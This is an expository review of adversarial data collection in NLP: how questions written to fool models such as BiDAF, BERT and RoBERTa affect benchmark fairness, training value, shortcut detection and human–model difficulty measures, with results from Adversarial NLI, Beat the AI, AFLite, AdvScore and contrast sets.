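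BiDAF learned almost nothing from the new questions, including those written to fool it, and its SQuAD score fell by more than 30 points. The model has no pre-training, so it may need far more than 10,000 examples of such varied questions. Bartolo and colleagues suspect a limit on what this type of model can learn from them.

Which model people tried to fool mattered more for performance on ordinary questions. Compared with training on SQuAD, training RoBERTa on questions written to fool BiDAF lowered its score by 2.8 points on SQuAD and raised it by 4.1 on Natural Questions. Training it on questions written to fool RoBERTa lowered those scores by 10.7 and 1.2 points. BERT showed the same decline. People trying to fool a stronger model write questions less like those people normally ask, and a model trained only on such questions gets worse at ordinary ones.

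Adding ordinary data solves most of this problem. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the RoBERTa questions and all of SQuAD, it scored 86.5 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. It scored 45.9 on RoBERTa questions, compared with 42.4 when the mixture contained BiDAF questions instead. Trying to fool the stronger model therefore produced somewhat better training data for hard questions, as long as the training set also included enough easy ones.

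These results do not hold for every model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* that ELECTRA did no better on the *Beat the AI* tests when trained on questions written to fool it than when trained on ordinary questions.

The three sets lost their usefulness as tests at different rates. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) describes a later ELECTRA model as the best on these questions at the time. That model scored 77.6 on the BiDAF questions, less than a point below people, but 63.2 on the RoBERTa questions, ten points below people. Questions written to fool a weak model therefore stayed useful for training after they had nearly stopped being useful for testing.

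### A test made of one model's mistakes

Using such questions to compare models raises a problem of fairness. Imagine 100 questions and three models. Models A and B are similar and each answer 80 questions correctly, and half of B's mistakes are on questions that A also gets wrong. Model C is weaker and answers 60 correctly, but its mistakes have nothing to do with A's. Someone now builds a "hard" test from the 20 questions that A got wrong:

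| Model | All 100 questions | The 20 questions A got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 (0%) |
| B | 80 | 10 (50%) |
| C | 60 | 12 (60%) |

Model C, the worst of the three, comes first on the new test. Model A scores zero, although it is as good as model B, and it would still score zero if it had answered 99 of the 100 questions correctly. Model B's score is also lowered because it resembles A.

The effect is milder in the *Beat the AI* data. Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD and all three sets of new questions. RoBERTa then outscored BERT by 74.1 to 71.0 on questions written to fool BiDAF and by 65.1 to 62.2 on those written to fool BERT, but BERT outscored RoBERTa by 54.2 to 52.7 on those written to fool RoBERTa. The choice of model to fool therefore changed which of the two scored higher.

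### What selection does to rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect with 18 models. Having people write a new test against each one would have been expensive, so for most of the study they used a program called AFLite, which removes the examples that a chosen model finds easy from an existing test:

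1. It takes a model with a little training on the task and uses it to turn each example into a vector.
2. It trains many simple classifiers on these vectors, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. It removes every test example that a large enough share of the classifiers gets right.
4. It repeats the last two steps with the remaining data until it finds few easy examples to remove.

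Phang and colleagues filtered SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice commonsense tests in this way, once with each of the 18 models. Then they tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on each filtered dataset.

Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. The rankings also changed from filter to filter. Some of this was unavoidable, because all scores on the NLI tests with the strongest filters lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky guesses could move a model several places. But when a test had been filtered with a model's own pre-trained version, that model nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose, which luck can't explain.

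The filter also tended to keep examples with doubtful labels. Five people had labelled each example in the SNLI and MultiNLI test data, and they agreed least on the examples that survived strong filters. Such examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the agreement figures can't distinguish these cases. People who try to fool a strong model probably also produce more doubtful examples, as the falling share of answerable questions in *Beat the AI* suggests.

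There is less evidence for tests written by people. Phang and colleagues trained models only on SNLI and MultiNLI, then tested them on Adversarial NLI. Most scored around chance on rounds 2 and 3, but RoBERTa, the model in the loop for those rounds, scored clearly below it. A test that is merely too hard should reduce a model to guessing, so a score below chance means that the test was selected for that model's errors. But these datasets were collected with only BERT and RoBERTa in the loop, and Phang and colleagues say that two models are too few for strong conclusions. The strongest models also still tended to do best on the human-written tests, so the selection did not overturn the overall ranking.

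### What a test loses when it drops the easy questions

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial selection even when it treats all models alike. A benchmark should cover the full range of skills that a task requires, but keeping only the examples a model gets wrong removes whatever that model already does well. Suppose the model in the loop handles negation perfectly. Writers can't fool it with negation, so the test will contain almost none, and a new model that ignores the word "not" will lose almost no points.

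They also point to a bad incentive. A new model can top such a leaderboard by making fewer mistakes than the model in the loop, or just different ones, as C does in the example above. A team could even aim for different mistakes, for instance by avoiding the earlier model's pre-training texts.

They propose instead to keep ordinary benchmarks and improve them with better data collection, more reliable labels, separate tests for social bias, and enough examples to tell good models apart. Collecting enough examples is expensive, because detecting an improvement from 98.0% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

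This cost is the best argument for adversarial selection. If a model answers 98% of a test correctly, researchers learn little about how to improve it from 98 of every 100 questions, and selection concentrates money and attention on the other two. Adversarial questions are therefore a good way to find a model's faults, but not to decide which of two models is better.

Bowman and Dahl accept adversarial evaluation in another form, a competition in which people try to fool several systems and the organizers compare how hard each one is to fool. Every model faces questions written to fool it, so no single model is at a disadvantage. They suggest holding such competitions occasionally and using an ordinary benchmark in between.

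### Selection with newer models

Developers still select test questions this way. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that assist scientists, drops every multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answer correctly, in order to remove questions that a model can answer from memory. Questions that only one of them got wrong are kept, so neither model starts with a score of zero, but both are still at a disadvantage compared with models that weren't used in the selection.

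A filter may also fail to remove the shortcut it targets. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of multiple-choice law questions built so that a model could not guess the answer from the options alone. The developers tested this by hiding the question, much as NLI models are tested without the premise, and filtered the items until Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items with the question hidden. The options still contained cues that a more capable model could use. The paper also reports signs that the surviving items reflect the blind guesses of the model that selected them, but this pattern rests on twelve data points and depends heavily on one.

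Someone could also exploit the problem. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, found small edits to questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, that kept the meaning but made one chosen model perform worse while barely affecting others. The edits were enough to change the models' ranking.

### Several models in the loop, or some ordinary questions

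Bartolo and colleagues suggest putting several models in the loop so that the questions depend less on any one of them. Adversarial NLI used several copies of one model, which doesn't help with weaknesses that all the copies share. RoBERTa's below-chance scores on that dataset are consistent with this.

Using a mixture of models would spread the penalty more widely but wouldn't remove it. In the invented example, ten questions fool both A and B, and if only those are kept, both models score zero. Thirty questions fool at least one of the two. If all thirty are kept, A and B each get ten right, and C would still lead with about eighteen. Phang and colleagues also recommend trying a diverse set of models, but they warn that this costs more and that the filter would still favor examples with doubtful labels.

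Adding ordinary questions to the test restores some of the lost coverage. If we combine the 20 questions that A got wrong with 80 new ones on which each model performs at its usual level, A scores $0 + 64 = 64$, B scores $10 + 64 = 74$ and C scores $12 + 48 = 60$. The weakest model is last again, but A still trails B by ten points, although the two do equally well on the new questions. It is safer to report scores on the two sets of questions separately and, as Phang and colleagues advise, not to judge how hard an adversarial test is by the score of the model that helped to build it.

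### Measuring whether a question is hard only for models

Another approach is to check afterwards whether the questions are in fact harder for models than for people. It is not enough to look for questions that "a human" can answer and "a computer" can't, because both people and models vary in ability, as *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) points out. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, therefore built a measure called AdvScore on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a skill $\beta_i$ for each person or model, and for each question a difficulty $\theta_j$ and a discriminability $\gamma_j$, which is how strongly skill affects the chance of success:

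$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

"What is a capital of Georgia?" has two answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi. Skill hardly helps with it, so its $\gamma_j$ is near zero and everyone's chance of answering correctly is near 50%. From the success rate alone, we could not distinguish it from a well-posed question that half the participants find too hard.

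AdvScore combines three quantities. The margin $\mu_j$ is the chance that a typical above-average person answers correctly, minus the same chance for a typical above-average model. The penalty $\delta_j$ measures how much the chances of success differ among the most skilled people, which Sung and colleagues take as a sign of ambiguity. The bonus $\kappa_j$ rewards questions that separate skilled participants from unskilled ones, and works out as $1 - e^{-\gamma_j}$:

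$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

Suppose skilled people have $\beta = 1$, skilled models have $\beta = 0$, and a question has $\theta = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. People then have a 73% chance of answering correctly and models have a 50% chance, so the margin is 0.23 and the score is about 0.36. If the question is vague and $\gamma$ is only 0.1, the margin shrinks to 0.02 and the score to 0.03.

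A dataset's score is the average over its questions. Sung and colleagues compared four datasets, using ten models released up to 2024:

| Dataset | Content | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia questions written for this study | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | The trivia questions from *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.13 |
| FM2 | True and false claims for fact-checking | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General-knowledge questions in two steps | −0.21 |

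A negative score means that the models did better than the people. Scores on FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since the 2022 models, and people lost much of their initial lead on TrickMe between 2020 and 2024. The score on AdvQA fell least. Its questions were written in 2023 to fool DistilBERT and T5, which were far weaker than GPT-4, so here too questions aimed at a weak model remained hard for a stronger one.

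AdvQA's lead is less impressive than it looks, because an editor and expert players had cut the dataset from 399 questions to 182. The participants also differed, since both crowdworkers and teams of trivia experts answered AdvQA questions, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one of these crowdworkers replied "No idea". A negative score can therefore mean that a dataset is easy for models or that the participants knew little trivia.

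AdvScore is also a poor tool for picking out the individual questions that only models find hard, though it can show that a dataset as a whole still favors people. The formula gives each participant one skill value for the whole dataset. If skilled people have a higher value than skilled models, the margin is positive for every question with a positive $\gamma_j$, regardless of how people and models performed on that question.

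It also needs many human answers, preferably from experts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same theory to answers from a panel of models instead, but its aim is to find mislabelled questions. Without human answers, nobody can tell whether a correctly labelled question is hard only for models or also for people.

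## Which shortcuts did the fooling examples expose?

When a model fails a question that people can answer, the failure alone doesn't show why. The model may rely on a shortcut, or it may lack a fact that people know. To learn more, researchers sorted the examples that had fooled models by the kind of reasoning they require.

### What kinds of inference fooled the models?

Nie and colleagues had a linguist tag 500 development examples from each round of Adversarial NLI, all of which had fooled the model. An example could have several of these tags:

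- **Numerical:** working with quantities, dates or ages.
- **Reference and names:** working out whom a pronoun refers to, or knowing that Ralph is a man's name.
- **Standard:** negation, comparison, cause and effect, or words such as "and".
- **Lexical:** word meanings, as when the context says that a journalist was assassinated and the hypothesis is that someone "laid waste to" him.
- **Tricky:** wordplay, changes of word order, or meanings that a writer implies without stating.
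- **Reasoning and facts:** outside knowledge, such as that Rwanda has no coast.

Williams and colleagues later tagged all 3,200 development examples with a finer scheme of 40 tags, in which "basic" covers both standard and lexical inferences. The linguist used a tag only if the feature helped to determine the label. A second expert tagged 200 of the examples, and the two agreed on 92% of the decisions about main types. The percentages for both studies were:

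| Type | 500 per round: 1 | 2 | 3 | All examples: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 38 | 32 | 10 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Reference and names | 13 | 20 | 18 | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Standard | 18 | 21 | 27 | 31.4 (basic) | 41.2 (basic) | 50.2 (basic) |
| Lexical | 13 | 21 | 27 | in basic | in basic | in basic |
| Tricky | 22 | 20 | 27 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Reasoning and facts | 53 | 59 | 63 | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

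The first study gives the share of numerical examples in round 3 as 10% in its table but 17% in its text. The table's average over the three rounds, 27%, is consistent with 10%. But the complete count of the round's 1,200 examples gives 20.3%, and a random sample of 500 of them would very rarely give a share as low as 10%. The 17% figure is therefore probably closer to the truth, unless the linguist applied the tag much more freely in the complete count.

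Numerical examples became much less common in round 3. Nie and colleagues suggest that training on the earlier rounds had improved the model, so writers had to find harder kinds of inference. The new kinds of text introduced in round 3 may also have contributed, since Wikipedia articles often begin with dates. Williams and colleagues found numerical reasoning in 39.7% of examples about Wikipedia passages, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for instructions and 3.5% for fiction.

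The Wikipedia figure appears to combine all three rounds. If so, about 40% of the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3 must have been numerical to produce the average of 39.7%. That is almost the same share as in round 1, so most of the drop seems to come from the new texts. The model may have improved with numbers, judging by its higher score on the numerical stress test, but writers with a Wikipedia passage still often fooled it with numerical examples.

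### Were some types harder than others?

Neither set of tags gives an error rate for each type, because the linguist tagged only examples that had fooled a model. Suppose 40% of these examples involve numbers. That would show a serious weakness if only 10% of all attempts involved numbers, but no particular weakness if 40% did. Calculating the error rates would require tagging the attempts that didn't fool the model too.

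Williams and colleagues instead measured the average probability a model gave to the correct label. The next table shows this average for one of the round 3 RoBERTa models, which had trained on data from the first two rounds. A model that spread its probability evenly over the three labels would score 0.33.

| Type | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
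| Basic | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reference and names | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Tricky | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning and facts | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The round 3 scores are low because writers chose those examples to fool this model or close copies of it. Within each round, scores for the different types differ by less than 0.1. Across all models, Williams and colleagues rank reference as the hardest type, followed by tricky inferences and outside knowledge. For this model, however, scores vary far more between rounds than between types, so the examples do not point to one faulty skill that explains most of the failures.

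The same problem affects their comparison of genres. This RoBERTa model gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia examples and between 0.22 and 0.26 on the other genres, so they conclude that Wikipedia is the easiest genre. But most of the Wikipedia examples come from the first two rounds, while all the others come from round 3, where people had selected examples that RoBERTa got wrong.

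### Could a model guess the label from the hypothesis?

Shortcuts in SNLI and MultiNLI let a model guess many labels without reading the premise. Nie and colleagues tested whether Adversarial NLI had the same problem by training RoBERTa on hypotheses alone:

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All NLI data | Context and hypothesis | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
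| All NLI data | Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 62.0 |
| Adversarial NLI | Context and hypothesis | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 86.3 |
| Adversarial NLI | Hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 51.9 |

On rounds 2 and 3, access to the context improved the score by only 2.6 and 1.6 points. Nie and colleagues considered whether the tests were very difficult or the training data was poor. They ruled out poor data because RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI also did well on MultiNLI. They concluded that the tests were too difficult for the best models of the time to beat a guess based on the hypothesis alone.

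That doesn't explain why the guess is so good. The labels are balanced, so a model with no useful cue should score about 33%. The model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses did no better, which suggests that the old cues no longer predicted the label. This is expected, because a hypothesis whose label they did predict would seldom have fooled a model trained on those datasets. But the model trained on Adversarial NLI hypotheses beat chance by 8 to 18 points, so the new data must contain cues of its own.

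Nie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some bias remains, for example that contradictions may contain more negation. Numbers may be another cue. In round 1, 46% of the examples tagged as numerical were contradictions, 37% were entailments and only 17% were neutral, so a model could improve its guesses by avoiding "neutral" when a hypothesis depends on a number.

Some of the advantage may also come from knowledge rather than an artifact. In one example, a motorcyclist hits a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." A model could reasonably predict entailment without the context because lampposts don't usually move.

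Both readings can be true. The data has artifacts, though weaker ones than SNLI, where the hypothesis-only model scored about 71%. The test was also hard for the models of 2019, especially RoBERTa, because writers had selected examples that it got wrong. XLNet, which was not used in the collection, scored 50.7% and 48.3% on rounds 2 and 3, slightly further above the hypothesis-only scores than RoBERTa. In the 2026 tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, OLMo 3 32B scored higher still without task training, so the context contains information that RoBERTa failed to use.

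Similar scores also don't prove that the full RoBERTa ignored the context, since it and the hypothesis-only model could have answered different examples correctly. A more direct check is to replace the premise with an uninformative one and see whether the model still gives the label that the hypothesis suggests. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) did this with SNLI and reported a gap of 23.3 points for RoBERTa, which scored below chance on the "hard" hypotheses. It takes this as evidence of a substantial bias towards the hypothesis.

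NLI examples written by language models also contain artifacts. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on such examples. The classifiers did much better on examples written by other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that different models leave similar cues.

### How did the questions change when people had to beat a model?

For question answering, Bartolo and colleagues compared the questions that fooled their three models with ordinary ones. They labelled 100 questions from each dataset by what a reader has to do to answer them, giving each question up to three of 13 labels. The passage states the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written to beat BiDAF. The questions that beat a model required more paraphrasing, more outside knowledge and more combining of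 separate facts. The need for outside knowledge and for combining facts became more common as the model in the loop got stronger.

The questions also began less often with "when" or "how" and more often with "which", "where" or "why". Fewer answers were names, dates or numbers, which models could often find by looking for a phrase of the right type.

The longest sequence of words that a question shared with its passage fell from 3.0 words in SQuAD to 2.0 in the RoBERTa questions. This looks like a sign that the models depended on matching words, but part of the drop may come from the instructions. The interface told workers that the AI was "quite smart" and to avoid words from the paragraph. SQuAD's workers also saw a reminder to use their own words, but they didn't have to fool a model. All three adversarial datasets used this interface, and the overlap was almost the same whichever model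 workers tried to fool.

Comparison questions seem to be a particular weakness of BiDAF. They made up 11% of the questions that beat BiDAF, but only 1% of those that beat BERT and 3% of those that beat RoBERTa. They also make up 60% of DROP, where BiDAF did far worse than the other two models. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that this is why BERT and RoBERTa learned more about DROP from the questions that beat BiDAF than from the other two sets.

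None of this proves that the models used a shortcut. A model that only matches words will fail on questions whose answer has to be inferred, and so will a model that understands literal statements but can't combine two of them. Both would answer most SQuAD questions correctly, and people trying to beat either one would stop asking literal questions.

### Other reasons for a wrong answer

**Missing knowledge.** More than half of the fooling examples in Adversarial NLI involve reasoning beyond the text. Many of these only require judging what is plausible, but between a fifth and a quarter of all examples depend on specific facts. If an example depends on Rwanda being landlocked, a model that has never learned this will get it wrong even if it interprets the text correctly. Some facts, such as the current year, weren't available to any model. To check for missing knowledge, one can ask the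 model for the fact separately or add it to the context. If the model then answers correctly, the failure was probably not a reading shortcut.

The model may disagree with a label because the example is ambiguous and people disagree too. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new judgements for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI examples on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The most common label changed for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MultiNLI ones. In one example, three of the original five annotators had said that a woman sitting on a bench "wearing headphones" is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

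The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the examples where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. An adversarial process will therefore tend to collect ambiguous examples. Suppose 10 of 100 examples are ambiguous, and a model gets 50% of these wrong but only 10% of the clear ones. It makes 5 errors on the ambiguous examples and 9 on the clear ones, so more than a third of the examples that fool it are ambiguous.

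Asking other people to confirm the label removes only some of these. Consider an example on which people split evenly between two labels. Under the rules of Adversarial NLI, both of the first two verifiers agree with the writer a quarter of the time. Half the time they disagree with each other, and the third then sides with the writer in half of these cases. The example passes with probability

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

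The study that collected 100 judgements per example did not include Adversarial NLI. The linguist who reviewed that dataset considered about 3% of the examples ambiguous, so ambiguity probably explains a minority of the failures. But examples that depend on a debatable opinion were three times as common in round 3 as in round 1, and they were the hardest for RoBERTa of the examples that require outside reasoning. Collecting more judgements per example would show how many of these have a clear answer.

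A model may fail on Adversarial NLI because the input looks unlike its training data, even if it uses no shortcut on familiar text. Models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI had mostly seen short premises, while nearly every context in Adversarial NLI is a long passage. Training on similar passages helped RoBERTa a great deal, but its accuracy stayed below 50% on rounds 2 and 3, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason for its errors. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because the model could have learned the new dataset's artifacts from the same training.

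The writers' explanations don't show which of these possibilities is correct. In one example, a crowd chants the name of a goose that has run onto a rugby field, and the hypothesis is that the crowd "believed they knew" its name. The writer guessed that the word "believe" had made the model choose neutral. The guess is plausible, but the writer saw only the model's probabilities and did not test a version without the word.

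### Changing a few words at a time

A stronger test starts with an example that the model answers correctly and changes only what matters to the answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to examples from ten existing datasets. The edits usually changed the correct answer but kept most of the wording, including any artifacts. The experts worked without a model in the loop so that the edits would not reflect one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes, which comes to about a week's work for 1,000 examples.

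An example $x$ and its edited versions form a contrast set $C(x)$. A model is consistent on the set if its prediction $\hat{y}$ is right every time:

$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

A set counts as consistent only if the model also gets the original example right, but the scores below for edited examples exclude the originals. These scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, accuracy for BoolQ and IMDb, and the share of correctly attached phrases for parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure).

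| Dataset | Task | Original | Edited | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions that need arithmetic or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref | Questions about who is meant | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| English parsing | What a phrase such as "with urgency" belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

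The parsing result is the clearest evidence of a shortcut. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes how they demanded them. The parser got both sentences right in 17.3% of pairs, while random guessing between the two reasonable choices would do so in 25%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser mostly decided from the words before the phrase and ignored what the phrase meant.

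This kind of test controls for several other explanations. The edited example has nearly the same length, topic and vocabulary as the original, so it is unlikely to be much less familiar to the model. A model that answered the original correctly probably has most of the knowledge it needs to answer the edited version. To check that the edits hadn't made the examples confusing, some of the researchers answered examples that others had edited. People scored 0.4 points lower on the edited IMDb reviews and 6.8 points lower on Quoref, where the model's score fell by 15.1 points.

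The control is imperfect. Some of the edits to DROP added a reasoning step, which could make a question harder even for a model that uses no shortcut. The model did better on these questions (67.5 F1) than on those where the experts changed the order of events (47.3), so the extra steps don't explain most of the drop. However, the researchers did not test people on DROP. Passing such a test also proves little, because a few edits can't cover every way a model might go wrong.

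None of the ten datasets covers NLI, but HANS applied a similar idea to it by swapping the subject and object of a sentence. BERT scored 0% on the swaps even though they contained no unfamiliar words. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a failure on a Wikipedia passage that also requires knowledge of geography. The edited SQuAD distractors worked the same way, since restoring a single place name from the question could make an attack succeed.

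Adversarial collection and minimal edits work best together. People who try to fool a model find failures that researchers had not predicted, and editing those examples can then show which words the model ignored.

### Similar cues in large language models

Larger models still use some cues of this kind. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) studied the frequency of each sentence's main predicate, such as its verb. In NLI data, an entailed hypothesis tends to have a more common predicate than its premise. The cue is often right because a specific statement often entails a more general one, and general words are usually more common than specific ones. It resembles the SNLI artifact where workers wrote "animal" for a dog.

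The study found that large language models tended to follow this cue, and that fine-tuning them on NLI data made them rely on it more. The fine-tuned models did poorly on examples where the frequencies pointed to the wrong answer. As with the older models, training on more inference examples strengthened a shortcut because it usually worked in those examples.

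## Did training on adversarial questions beat training on ordinary ones?

Training a model on questions that fool it helps it answer other questions of that kind. *Adversarial NLI* and *Beat the AI* don't settle whether the same number of ordinary questions would have helped as much. *Adversarial NLI* had no control group, and the control in *Beat the AI* was SQuAD questions that other people had written years earlier under different instructions. Kaushik and colleagues made the comparison in a randomised study with crowdworkers. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on earlier adversarial tests than models trained on ordinary ones, but worse on most other datasets.

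### How the experiment worked

The workers wrote questions about 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model in the loop. All three groups saw the same passages and almost the same instructions, and wrote five questions per passage. Without random assignment, the more skilled workers might have chosen the better-paid task, and their skill would have looked like an effect of the method.

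After training on 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, BERT scored 73.1% exact match on other questions from that dataset, and ELECTRA scored 74.2%.

Every worker earned $0.75 for a set of five questions, which took two to three minutes in pilot studies. The adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so fooling it five times doubled the pay. As in *Beat the AI*, a question fooled the model if the F1 between the worker's answer and the model's was below 40%. But workers did not have to keep trying until they succeeded, and the researchers also kept the questions the model answered correctly.

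A fourth group of workers checked about 20% of the questions. If at least a fifth of a writer's checked questions were faulty, the researchers discarded all of that writer's work. 984 people took part, 741 of them as writers. They produced over 150,000 questions in seven months, at a cost of about $50,000.

### Separating the attempt from the success

An adversarial dataset can differ from an ordinary one for two reasons. People write differently when they are trying to fool a model, and researchers often keep only the questions that succeed. To measure the two effects separately, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets from passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT. If three of the five adversarial questions about a passage had fooled it, they put:

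- those three questions in the "fooled" set;
- three questions, drawn at random from the same five, in the "random" set;
- three questions, drawn at random from those that the group without a model wrote about this passage, in the "standard" set.

The three sets therefore cover the same passages, with the same number of questions about each passage and 11,330 training questions per set. The researchers built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA, with 14,556 questions each. Comparing the random set with the standard set shows how trying to fool a model changes the training data, and comparing it with the fooled set shows the added effect of keeping only the questions that fooled the model.

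The fooled and random sets for BERT contain an average of 3.3 questions per passage. If the researchers drew that many at random from five, at least about two thirds of the random set must also have fooled BERT. The experiment therefore compared a set in which every question fooled the model with one in which most did.

### Better on adversarial tests

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times and tested them first on the three kinds of questions from *Beat the AI*. These are the exact match scores for two of the models after training on the BERT sets:

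| Model | Training set | BiDAF questions | BERT questions | RoBERTa questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Fooled | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 |
| RoBERTa | Random | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| BERT | Fooled | 25.1 | 14.6 | 11.0 |
| BERT | Random | 29.6 | 16.4 | 12.4 |
| BERT | Standard | 30.1 | 14.0 | 9.1 |

On adversarial tests, the benefit of training on adversarial questions depended on the model. RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher when trained on questions that BERT had answered incorrectly than when trained on standard ones. BERT gained much less, and it lost five points on the BiDAF questions.

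### Worse on most other tests

The researchers then tested on twelve datasets from a 2019 competition on question answering across domains, including biomedical research, news articles, film plots and school textbooks. BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve after training on standard questions than on adversarial ones. On BioASQ, the biomedical dataset, it scored 35.1% with the standard set and 23.5% with the fooled set. The largest gap was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. BERT scored 41.2% there with the standard set and 27.2% with the fooled set.

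Averaging the exact match scores over all twelve datasets gives:

| Model | Fooled | Random | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Some of BERT's loss may come from unstable training. Its SQuAD score had a standard deviation of 7.6 points between runs after training on the fooled set, compared with 0.4 after training on the standard set. RoBERTa's scores varied little with either set, so its average loss of six points is more reliable evidence.

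The main exception is DROP, which contains many questions about numbers. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it with the fooled set, 38.1% with the random set and 24.4% with the standard set. ELECTRA also did better when trained on adversarial questions, but BERT did not. DROP is the only one of the twelve that Kaushik and colleagues describe as adversarially built, so this result fits the pattern from the other adversarial tests.

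Teams with an existing dataset would normally add new questions to it instead of starting again, so the researchers also trained models on the original 23,100 questions plus each of the new sets. The averages over the twelve datasets were:

| Model | Original only | With fooled | With random | With standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.2 | 29.3 | 33.6 | 35.4 |
| RoBERTa | 46.6 | 42.2 | 47.0 | 47.7 |

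Standard questions were still the best addition on average, though the random adversarial ones came close. For RoBERTa, adding the fooled set was worse than adding nothing. Testing only on questions from the original source would have hidden these differences, because both models scored between 72% and 73% there whichever set the researchers added.

RoBERTa's scores followed the same order with the sets built with ELECTRA in the loop, but the differences were smaller. RoBERTa averaged 43.4 after training on the fooled set, 45.0 on the random set and 45.6 on the standard set. The other two models' scores in this half of the study are harder to trust. BERT scored 56.4% on SQuAD after training on the standard set that matched the BERT questions, but 31.5% after training on the larger standard set that matched the ELECTRA questions. The same kind of writers produced both sets under the same instructions,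 so the difference probably comes from the training runs or the choice of passages.

### Why did random questions teach more than successful ones?

Training on the random set gave better results than training on the fooled set on nearly all of the out-of-domain tests. Even on new questions that had fooled the original BERT, BERT scored higher after training on the random set (37.7%) than after training on the fooled set (34.4%). Kaushik and colleagues conclude that people's attempts to fool a model explain the results better than the success of those attempts.

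This fits the gains on adversarial tests, since RoBERTa gained about as much from the random questions as from those that fooled the model in the loop. It fits the losses elsewhere less well, because most of them came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Switching from standard to random questions lowered the three models' average scores by 1.3 to 3.0 points, and switching from random questions to those that fooled the model lowered them by another 4.6 to 6.8. For RoBERTa, leaving out DROP raises the first figure from 1.3 to 2.6 points, but the second stays at 4.7.

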